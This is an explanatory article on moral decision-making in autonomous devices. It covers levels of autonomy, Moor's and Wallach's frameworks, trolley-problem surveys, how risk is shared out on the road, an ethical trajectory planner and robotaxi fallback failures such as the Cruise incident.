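# Moral decisions in autonomous devices, from driverless cars to household robots

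## What makes a device autonomous and a decision moral

An autonomous device is a machine that senses its surroundings and selects its actions without a person deciding each one at the time. Examples include driverless taxis, robot vacuum cleaners, robot lawn mowers and some of the machines that help old or disabled people at home. These devices move among people, pets and property, and sometimes end up in morally charged situations, where their action or inaction can harm or wrong someone. Machine ethics is the study of how a machine ought to act in such situations and whether anyone can build it to do so. The writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in 1987, and researchers held a first symposium on putting the idea into practice in 2005. Driverless cars have probably drawn most of the public attention since.

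"Autonomous" and "moral" each have several meanings, and arguments about robots often slide from one meaning to another.

### Sensing, choosing, acting

Roboticists divide what a robot does into three steps: sense, plan, act. When a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into a chair leg, a switch behind the bumper closes (sense), the program picks "reverse, turn, try another heading" (plan), and the wheels carry that out (act). The sensors then give new readings from the robot's new position, and the cycle starts again.

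A thermostat runs a cycle too, but hardly anyone calls it a robot. Its planning step is a fixed rule that turns the furnace on when the temperature drops below the setting. This is an automatic response, and cars have many of them. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for self-driving vehicles, excludes automatic emergency braking from driving automation because the brake intervenes only for a moment and the driver remains the driver.

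How long a device works unattended can't be all that separates the autonomous from the automatic, since a thermostat works all winter. A thermostat handles only a narrow range of situations. It has one reading and one switch, and its designer can describe every situation it will meet in a line or two. In engineering, autonomy means how much a device does without human direction, and over how wide a range of situations. By that definition, automatic and autonomous devices differ only in degree.

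Philosophers usually mean something else by autonomy. For Kant, an autonomous person acts on a moral law that she gives herself, and later writers tie the word to free will and self-government. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes self-sufficiency, the capability to do a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the capability to choose one's own goals. Engineers who praise a robot's autonomy mostly mean self-sufficiency. A robotaxi can cross a city without a human driver, but it doesn't choose its destination. Setting its own goals would not make a machine autonomous in Kant's sense, because choosing a goal is different from binding oneself to a principle.

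### Degrees of autonomy

SAE's scale for cars has six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 (driver assistance) a system handles either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and at Level 2 (partial automation) it handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. From Level 3 up, the system performs the entire "dynamic driving task", which covers the "real-time operational and tactical functions" of driving in traffic (quoted by the American standards body ANSI, 2018). Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021) reports that SAE now calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and keeps "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5, to stop people confusing the two groups.

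At Level 3 (conditional automation), a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 (high automation), nobody needs to be ready as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets in certain weather. Level 5 (full automation) has no such restriction.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 probably matters most for ethics, because the system no longer relies on a person to take over when it cannot cope. An earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016) treats driving and fallback as separate functions, because a system may be able to do all the driving and still be unable to cope when something breaks or conditions change. A fallback action is what a device does when it cannot continue its task safely, usually stopping or pulling over. The two levels differ a little less sharply than their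 numbering suggests, since the 2021 revision also allows some automated fallback at Level 3, according to the society's magazine, SAE Update (2021).

A level describes the feature that is running at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 0 on the next. The driving task excludes strategic choices about whether, when and where to travel, so someone still has to make those choices for a Level 5 car.

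There is no equally settled scale of autonomy for robots in general. *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Beer, Fisk and Rogers, proposes a ten-level scale based on who does the sensing, planning and acting. The scale starts from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance.

| Level | Sense | Plan | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
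| 1. Manual teleoperation | person | person | person |
| 2. Action support | both | person | both |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | both | person | both |
| 4. Batch processing | both | person | robot |
| 5. Decision support | both | both | robot |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | both | both | robot |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | both | both | robot |
| 8. Supervisory control | both | robot | robot |
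| 9. Executive control | robot | robot, given a goal | robot |
| 10. Full autonomy | robot | robot | robot |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 have identical entries in the table but differ in who takes the initiative. At Level 5 the person picks the plan, at Level 6 the person steps in when the robot is struggling, and at Level 7 the robot asks for help. Levels 2 and 3 differ in the same way. At Level 2 the person prompts the robot to grip an object, while at Level 3 the robot steers away from a wall without being asked. This difference matters more for ethics than it appears to in the table, because a Level 7 robot has to detect that it is in difficulty before it can ask for help, and a robot that can detect a jammed wheel may be unable to detect that it is frightening someone.

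Beer and colleagues insist that autonomy is relative to a task and a place, so that "is this robot autonomous?" is the wrong thing to ask. They also look for a number. One candidate is the share of time the robot works unaided, but a slow robot or a clumsy remote control distorts that, so they suggest counting subtasks as a supplement:

$$\text{autonomy} = \frac{\text{subtasks the robot completes}}{\text{subtasks the goal requires}}$$

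Their own example is the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner. By this measure, a basic model scores 1 if the task is to vacuum a flat floor. The same model scores 0.25 if the task also includes picking things up off the floor, cleaning the filter and emptying the bin, because it does only one of the four subtasks. On a staircase it scores 0.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) object that a scale like Beer's tracks only how much a person is involved. Their literature review, *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, identifies six distinct forms of autonomy, and they argue that the choice of concept changes what a finding means. For example, people who hesitate to deal with a robot may dislike losing control, if autonomy means less control for the user, or may feel threatened by the robot's intelligence, if autonomy means a sophisticated mind.

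The objection is strong here because the label "fully autonomous" can hide who sets the goals. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of robots that help people through social interaction, classes a robot as fully autonomous even when a person told it to fetch food or clean the room, as long as the robot handled every action itself. For clinics, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what its software can recommend, how far the work proceeds without input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and stays accountable. A single number for the level of autonomy leaves out who fills those last three roles, and much of the moral argument depends on that.

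### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In a broad sense, a decision is moral whenever it affects someone's interests. A vacuum cleaner that rolls over a ladybird has then made a moral decision, or its designers have. In a narrower sense, whatever makes the decision must also take those interests into account. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2006) covered the range between these senses with four kinds of agent, distinguished by how much of the ethics is in the machine itself.

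An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time is one. Almost any device fits this definition, so it uses the word "agent" loosely.

An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose design keeps it from acting wrongly, even though it doesn't represent moral considerations. Moor's examples include the cash machine and the autopilot. A cash machine hands over the right amount because its makers built it to, without any representation of honesty. Design can also make a machine act wrongly, as with a slot machine built to keep people playing for as long as possible.

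An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations, such as harms, promises or duties, and uses them to choose what to do. The usual comparison is with a chess program, which holds a model of the board, works out the legal moves and compares them. MedEthEx, a learning program in medical ethics, is a small example of an explicit ethical agent.

A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Adult human beings qualify but no device does, and Moor left open whether a machine ever could.

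The first two kinds are easy to confuse. The robots that replaced human jockeys in camel races are impact agents by Moor's definition, because they changed the jockeys' safety and livelihoods and their design did not have to keep them from acting wrongly. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council, however, the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach cited them as Moor's classic case of an implicit agent.

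Most of the later argument concerns the boundary between implicit and explicit agents, but devices on either side of it can behave identically. Two robots might each bring an old man pills that he refuses. One follows a script: it waits half an hour, offers the pills again, and calls the nurse if he refuses a second time. The other estimates how much harm a missed dose would do, gives some weight to the man's wish to be left alone, compares the options, and arrives at the same three steps. The first is an implicit agent, because its designers did the weighing in advance, and the second is an explicit one. Their behavior would differ only in a situation the designers hadn't anticipated, for instance if the man had already taken his pills and the robot's record was wrong.

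### Two axes: autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Moor sorts machines into distinct kinds, but Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, preferred a continuum. They called the software of their day "ethically blind" because no explicit moral reasoning went into its decisions. Their scheme has two axes, autonomy and sensitivity. Wallach told Yale Scientific, a student magazine, that autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, and sensitivity is what inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy and a trace of ethical sensitivity, all supplied by the designer. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and very little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx is the reverse, because it handles moral considerations but can't act on them. The axes are therefore independent, and making a machine more capable doesn't by itself make it more ethically sensitive.

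Wallach and Allen mark out three regions on this map. Operational morality, at the low end of both axes, is moral conduct that designers and users have fixed in advance. Functional morality is a machine's own capacity to assess morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. Full moral agency, which human beings have, is at the high end of both axes. These regions only roughly match Moor's kinds of agent. For example, Moor lists the autopilot as an implicit agent, while Wallach and Allen put it in the functional region, apparently because of its autonomy alone.

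In the Carnegie Council talk, Wallach distinguished operational from functional morality by context. Operational morality suits closed contexts, where designers know roughly what the machine will meet and can program a response to each challenge. Functional morality is needed in open contexts, or for systems whose actions even their designers can't predict. Drawing the line by context can give a different result from drawing it by the device's abilities. Moving a device from a factory cell into a family kitchen opens the context without improving the device's ability to notice what matters there, so it may need functional morality and lack it. Wallach uses the term "frames problem" for the underlying difficulty of how a system recognizes that its situation is morally significant, or which of its data bear on that.

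Neither axis has a unit, so placing a device on them is a judgment about a typical machine.

A thermostat is close to a hammer in both autonomy and sensitivity to moral features. It acts without help, but it controls only temperature. Yale Scientific notes that it is sensitive to temperature, though temperature matters morally only when it affects someone. A thermostat set to 10 degrees leaves the heating off in a warmer room, even if a sick woman is there.

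The robot vacuum cleaner is much more autonomous than the previous example, since it finds its way around rooms that its designers never saw. But it has hardly any more ethical sensitivity, because its bumper switch responds the same way to a toe as to a table leg.

A robot mower has about as much autonomy as the vacuum cleaner, perhaps somewhat more because it works outdoors and unattended for longer. Its blades make it more dangerous, but danger is not one of the two axes, and a device can become much more dangerous without moving along either. Danger does give designers a reason to build in safeguards, and a safeguard such as blades that stop when someone lifts the machine is purely operational morality.

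A powered wheelchair that steers itself is harder to place. If it only nudges the user away from walls, it belongs at Level 3 of Beer's scale, with less autonomy than the vacuum cleaner. If the user just picks a destination, it belongs much higher. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes an assistive robot with a similar range. The user can give it step-by-step commands, choose a landmark for it to travel to, or name a food or drink and leave the rest to the robot. The wheelchair's sensors measure distances, so its ethical sensitivity is low. But it can raise a serious moral question even when it scores low on both axes, because every time it corrects the joystick it overrides a person's decision about where her own body goes.

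A care robot that reminds, fetches and monitors has moderate autonomy. To be useful, it needs more ethical sensitivity than the devices discussed so far, because it must at least register a refusal or a fall. As long as designers can foresee those events and script the responses, the robot stays in the operational region, even if the script is fairly long. It would cross into functional morality if it weighed a refusal for itself, as the second pill robot did.

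The robotaxi has the most autonomy of the six. It operates at Level 4, with no driver on board to take over, although SAE's 2021 revision also defines forms of remote support. It ranks above the vacuum cleaner on ethical sensitivity because its sensors distinguish pedestrians and cyclists from parked cars, and that information bears directly on people's lives. How far above is unclear. It belongs in the functional region if we follow the precedent of the autopilot, but the stricter test calls for evidence that its planning software compares people's interests. Giving a cyclist more room because an engineer set a wider margin doesn't show that.

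### Acting as a moral agent would

A robotaxi can act rightly or wrongly even if it understands nothing and has no free will. We can ask which of the available actions would be right, or least bad, given who stands to get hurt, without settling whether the robotaxi understands what it is doing or deserves praise or blame. Parents make the same distinction when a three-year-old pushes another child off a wall. They can say firmly that he ought not to have done it without thinking him wicked. A pedestrian in front of the taxi has the same interest in not being hit, whatever goes on inside the software.

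The designers of a cash machine make its choices for it, because they wrote down every response. It is less convincing to say the same of systems like AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its programmers gave it procedures for selecting moves but could not predict the moves, many of which were beyond their own skill at the game. Asking how such a device should choose amounts to asking which procedure people should install, judged by the actions it produces. That question makes sense without a theory of machine minds.

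Theories disagree about whether a machine can have intentions or understanding. Daniel Dennett held that we may call a chess computer an intentional system if the best way to predict it is to treat it as wanting to win, and that there is no further fact about inner experience to settle. John Searle replied to claims of machine understanding with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. People outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of it. Even if Searle is right, the man's answers are still correct or incorrect. Similarly, a machine with no understanding can do what a decent person would have done, or fail to.

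Many philosophers use the term "artificial moral agent" in a functional sense, to mean a machine built to reason about right and wrong in a situation without real-time human input. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or that it can be blamed for what it does, and people disagree about whether such machines should be built. On the usual view, responsibility requires free will and real intentions, so only people can be blamed. When no person seems fairly answerable, the result is called a "responsibility gap".

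The separation works when the outcome is what matters, such as who gets hit or whether the pills get taken. But some acts, such as comforting someone, get part of their worth from the feeling behind them. Wallach accepts that simulated empathy may make social robots easier to deal with, but he still objects to robots that pretend to have feelings they are incapable of. A driverless car rarely has to console anyone, but a care robot might do so every day. For that part of its work, the question of what is going on inside the robot is much harder to set aside.

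## The moral questions raised by driverless cars

Most writing on the ethics of driverless cars is about who gets hurt, how badly and how often. People tend to mix three questions together. If the car can't avoid hitting someone, whom should it hit? On an ordinary trip, how should it divide small risks among the people around it? And what should it do when it can no longer drive safely? Newspapers have mostly covered the first question. A robotaxi may never have to choose whom to hit, but on almost every trip it has to decide how much room to give a cyclist.

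### Choosing whom to hit

In an unavoidable-harm dilemma, every available action injures someone, and the device's choice determines who is hurt. The standard model is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a well-known variant there is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge in front of it. Both cases trade one life for five, but people judge them differently. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses "the trolley problem" to mean the puzzle of why some people, using some methods, may kill a few to save many when others may not. He recalls that Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance in 1996. Its makers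 had to program it either to always put reaching the hospital quickly first, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or to never do so.

Psychologists later put car versions of these cases to the public. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of US residents. Most of the questions involved a choice between saving the car's passengers and saving a group of pedestrians.

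| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 50 for a car that always protects its passengers, 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative |
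| 4 | 267 | Median points for a car that kills its passenger to save ten: 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying: 59 without such a law, 21 with it |

Survey respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, and wanted others to drive them, but preferred to buy a car that would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to free-ride on everyone else's sacrifice. Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, as with childhood vaccination, but respondents disliked compulsion in this case and said it would put them off buying. A law requiring self-sacrifice might therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying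 a technology that reduces crashes.

That last step depends on what people said in 2015 about a product nobody could buy. Even the protective car got a median rating of only 50 in Study 3, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes at the start of a new public issue might not last. Passengers also hail robotaxis rather than buy them. They might refuse to ride in one that could sacrifice them, but the surveys didn't cover that.

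The same research group then built a website, the Moral Machine, to find out which victims people would choose. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors judged 13 accidents per session. In one, a driverless car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The website varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people involved, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

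Since many factors changed at once, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each factor alone changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young people over old. Young characters had a 0.49 higher probability of being spared than old ones, which means about three in four votes would go to the young in a straight choice between the two groups. About 493,000 participants also filled in a survey about themselves, and none of the six traits it covered, such as income or religion, reversed any of the preferences. Countries differed more. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters and varied, for example, in how strongly people favored the young.

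An ethics commission of the German transport ministry had already proposed rules for such cases in 2017. As Awad and colleagues report them, Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, which agrees with the survey's results. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with those results, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues don't claim that governments must follow public opinion, but they predict a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices children.

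The backlash may well come, but it isn't a good reason to abandon Rule 9. Participants also favored executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, though less strongly. Anyone who wants a car to favor children because people voted for it needs some other reason to ignore their votes for executives, and the choice would then depend on that reason rather than on the votes.

### Objections to the trolley comparison

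In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix similarly objects to engineers using moral dilemmas as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset plus a measure of performance on it. If a program labels 85% of a set of photographs correctly, other researchers can try to beat that score. A month after the Moral Machine paper, three of the researchers behind it helped propose a voting-based system that would automate decisions by aggregating people's opinions on ethical dilemmas. A car that matched the average vote every time would score perfectly, but the score would measure only its agreement with the voters, because survey data would be standing in for moral facts. People with easy internet access are also overrepresented among the voters.

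LaCroix's objection is convincing against benchmarks, but surveys still have a more modest use. *How does the method change what we measure*, a study comparing dilemmas in text and virtual reality, treats such surveys as a way to find where intuition conflicts with theory or regulation, and does not claim to prescribe how cars should behave. In the conflict over Rule 9, for example, a government can learn from the survey that it needs to explain its rule, even if it doesn't change it.

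In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids criticized the comparison between trolley cases and real crashes on three grounds. The bystander at the switch decides alone and on the spot, whereas many people decide a car's responses well in advance. Trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, but in a real crash it matters a lot who ran a red light. The bystander also knows exactly what each option will do, while a car has only estimates.

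Other critics think the comparison is morally objectionable. Nyholm describes John Harris's view that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoon-like pictures. Harris also rejects the idea of a car "targeting" some people to spare others. Nassim JafariNaimi argues that the dilemmas reduce ethics to numbers and leave out uncertainty and long-term consequences.

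Nyholm himself defends the comparison with trolley cases, arguing that even listing the differences helps to clarify what matters in real crashes. This seems right, and his 2016 paper is an example. But his argument only supports using trolley cases to think about crashes, which isn't enough to justify deriving a car's settings from them.

### Can good driving prevent the dilemma?

Many engineers think the trolley problem is irrelevant to driverless cars. David Twohig, a former head of Waymo's "future automotive" department, said in an interview that journalists and philosophers discuss the problem but engineers don't, because a driverless car must never get into that situation. Its makers design it never to react too late. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), a French report of the interview, adds that Volvo Autonomous Solutions also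 disputes the problem's premise.

Designers can aim to keep a driverless car out of situations where a crash is unavoidable. For example, a car that slows down beside a row of parked vans has more options if a child runs out. But other road users can defeat this aim. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of a driverless car waiting at a traffic light with vehicles on every side while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car will get hit. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every possible movement ends in a collision. On public roads, software can make such states less likely but can't rule them out.

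Even with no human drivers on the road, driverless cars would still encounter some surprises. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) cites 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists in the US in 2000.

A car in an inevitable collision state does not always have an interesting choice to make, since sometimes every option hurts the same person. Where the options do differ, Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that the general control software will determine the car's response if nobody programs one for such crashes.

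Perhaps an emergency stop is a good enough general response to trolley problems. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that the best emergency stop is the optimal response in all of these hypothetical cases. One reason to favor braking is that steering and braking share the same limited tire grip, so a car that swerves hard can't also brake as hard. Many people seem happy with this default. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, cites a study in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop whether or not that gave the best outcome. Goodall, however, writes in his paper on crashes that at highway speeds it is often more effective to combine braking with swerving, or even to swerve and accelerate.

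Driverless cars could also follow a legal default. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* holds that a car may not violate its duty of care to other people, for instance by swerving into a law-abiding driver to avoid a cyclist. The car has to resolve the conflict with whoever caused it, without involving anyone else. This rule avoids comparing the worth of victims and matches what most drivers expect of each other. It is less helpful when nobody is at fault, such as when a deer jumps out or the car's brakes fail.

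No one knows how often driverless cars will face moral dilemmas. Awad and colleagues note that drivers who die in crashes can't report whether they faced one, and that survivors may not have realized they did. The best-known early deaths involved errors of perception rather than a choice between lives. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to LaCroix, its software apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers. Engineers who say good design makes dilemmas impossible are wrong, but they are probably right that perception deserved more effort than dilemmas did.

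### Sharing out risk on an ordinary street

Road traffic raises moral questions even when nobody crashes. A passenger car at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded truck about eight, and no software can predict everything that other people will do in that time. Some risk therefore remains at any useful speed, and the car's movements affect who bears it. Goodall holds that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, and his examples include crossing the center line to give a cyclist more room. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued for studying such everyday situations, partly because of their scale. A software setting applies the choice a driver would make about one cyclist to every cyclist the fleet passes.

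In this context, a person's risk is the probability that a collision hurts her multiplied by its severity:

$$R_i = p_i \times H_i$$

Suppose a driverless car can pass a cyclist in one of two lane positions: A, close to the cyclist, or B, further out and nearer the oncoming traffic. The numbers are invented, and all risks are in units of one in a million.

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Difference | Highest individual risk |
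|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Position B | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

A car may have to choose between two options, A and B, that carry the same total risk. If it only minimizes total risk, it can't choose between them. Under an equality principle, which favors small differences in risk, it should choose B. It should also choose B if the aim is to protect the worst-off person, since the highest individual risk is 1.2 in B and 1.8 in A.

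The example gets harder if the passenger's risk in position B rises to 1.5. The total risk in B becomes 2.4, so minimizing the total favors A, but equality and concern for the worst-off still favor B. Somebody then has to decide how much extra total risk is acceptable for a fairer division.

None of these principles is safe to use alone. A car guided only by equality would choose a position that gave both people a risk of 1.8 over position A, even though this choice would harm the passenger and help nobody. Minimizing the sum can penalize people for protecting themselves. Goodall points out that a car following this principle would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating if it had to choose between two. A car that minimized the cost of damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

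The formula also hides a moral judgment inside the severity term. In the paper on crashes, Goodall imagines a bus veering into a driverless car's lane on a narrow bridge. The car can drive off the bridge (a certain, severe crash), hit the bus head-on (a moderate crash), or try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash only if the bus swings back in time and otherwise ends in a severe one. Suppose we give a severe crash a score of 10 and a moderate one a score of 6. If $q$ is the probability that the bus swings back, squeezing past has the lower expected severity when

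$$10(1-q) < 6, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.4.$$

If the moderate crash had a score of 8, a probability above 0.2 would be enough. The sensors can help estimate $q$, but a person has to decide how bad each injury is compared with the others, and that decision can change what the car does.

A car's speed also distributes risk between its passengers, who want to arrive, and the people it might hit. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child walking to school in Santa Monica, California. The child was not badly hurt. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026), a blogger's account from the site, reports that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph in a zone where the limit is 15 mph when children are present. Equally hard braking over the same distance removes the same amount of squared speed, here 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car starting at 15 mph would have stopped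 before reaching the child. This rough calculation assumes the same point of detection, but it suggests that the choice of speed mattered more than anything the car could have decided in the last second.

### Building fairness into a trajectory planner

Engineers have turned these principles into working software. A trajectory planner is the part of a driverless car's program that picks the path for the next few seconds. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works in four steps:

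1. It generates many possible trajectories from the car's current position and calculates a risk for each road user on each of them.
2. It sorts the trajectories into validity levels. One test is whether a trajectory exceeds a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available level.
4. It executes the cheapest one and, after a single time step, starts again.

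For the probability half of the risk, a neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. For the severity half, a formula estimates harm on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). It depends heavily on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of road users A and B, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed, which depends on each one's speed and the angle between their paths. Cyclists fare badly in collisions with cars because the lighter road user takes more of the change in speed. If a cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg and the car weighs 1,800 kg, the cyclist takes about 95% of the change and the car about 5%. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted their harm curve to US crash records, separately for protected road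 users, such as car occupants, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians. They left out age and sex, in line with the German Rule 9.

The maximum acceptable risk limits which maneuvers the car may make. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. The car may exceed the limit only when no valid trajectory is left. In normal driving the planner weighs risk, comfort and progress toward the destination, but when there is no valid trajectory it considers only risk.

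The risk cost has four terms:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The first, $J_B$, is the average risk over all road users, so minimizing it also minimizes the total risk. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. $J_M$ is the greatest harm that could happen to anyone, whatever its probability. $J_R$ is a discount for people responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Each $w$ is a weight.

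In the lane example with the passenger's risk at 1.5, $J_B$ is 1.05 for position A and 1.2 for position B, while $J_E$ is 1.5 for A and 0.6 for B. If the planner uses just these two terms, it chooses A only if $w_B$ is more than six times $w_E$. People who disagree about which position is fair can at least see that they disagree about this ratio.

The term for the worst-off behaves less intuitively. Suppose a collision would have a severity of 0.6 for the cyclist and 0.3 for the passenger in either position. The greatest possible harm is then 0.6, so $J_M$ is the same for both positions, even though B halves the cyclist's chance of being hit. Protecting the person at highest risk and protecting the person facing the worst injury are different principles, though both are called "maximin". Geisslinger and colleagues chose the version based on injury because the other terms never measure severity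 separately from probability. They also raise the term to a power to reduce its influence, since it ignores how unlikely most collisions are.

The responsibility discount is probably the most debatable part. Its advantage is that it discourages pedestrians from stepping out in front of a car and counting on it to stop. Geisslinger and colleagues also assign a little responsibility to all motorized road users, in proportion to their mass, because these users bring most of the danger into traffic. The discount can never reach 100%, so the planner always gives some weight to a rule-breaker's safety. But the researchers concede that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

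The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" version that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one. The car's own risk was similar or slightly higher, and any increase was smaller than the reduction in risk for vulnerable road users.

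The results from simulated accidents were less clear. Harm to vulnerable road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the simulations couldn't test the responsibility term. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a planner can shift estimated risk away from cyclists and pedestrians with little added risk to its passengers. It remains unclear whether such a planner would prevent injuries on real streets.

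*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared planners that differed in whose risks they took into account. The one that balanced the risks of all road users reduced overall traffic risk the most, but exposed the car itself to slightly more risk, much as human drivers do. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the average-risk, equality and maximin principles as costs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to drive by trial and error.

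Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights for their test and did not propose final values. They want society to agree on those, perhaps with some room for an owner's preferences. People who wouldn't buy a self-sacrificing car might also object to one that moves them closer to oncoming traffic, though a change in risk of about one in a million is much easier to accept than being in a car programmed to sacrifice them.

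### Stopping, pulling over and making things worse

A Level 4 car has to perform its fallback action without a driver's help. Stopping or pulling over is usually the cautious choice and avoids the moral difficulties, but it can also injure people.

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, as its designers had intended after such a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) cites the dragging as a difference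 between Cruise and Waymo.

Pulling over is normally a sensible rule, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. After this collision, though, staying still was clearly the better choice. No principle for weighing lives would have helped, because the software didn't detect that a person was under the car. Wallach's frames problem, the difficulty of recognizing that a situation is morally significant, describes the failure better than the trolley problem does.

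A more cautious rule would keep the car where it is after any collision until a person has checked. Under that rule, the woman would not have been dragged, but cars would also be left standing in traffic after minor bumps. Designers have to choose between these errors in advance, and their choice affects who bears the risk, just as a car's position in its lane does.

Stopping creates another problem when many cars do it at once. The Telegraph India reports that more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled at the same time in Wuhan in 2026, stranding passengers and snarling traffic, and that China suspended new licenses for autonomous vehicles. Cars with human drivers break down too, but hardly ever a hundred at once in one city. An ambulance can usually get around one stopped car, but it may not get through if cars have stopped at several junctions in a row. A fallback that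 is nearly harmless for one vehicle can therefore be dangerous for a fleet, and tests on single cars would not reveal the danger.

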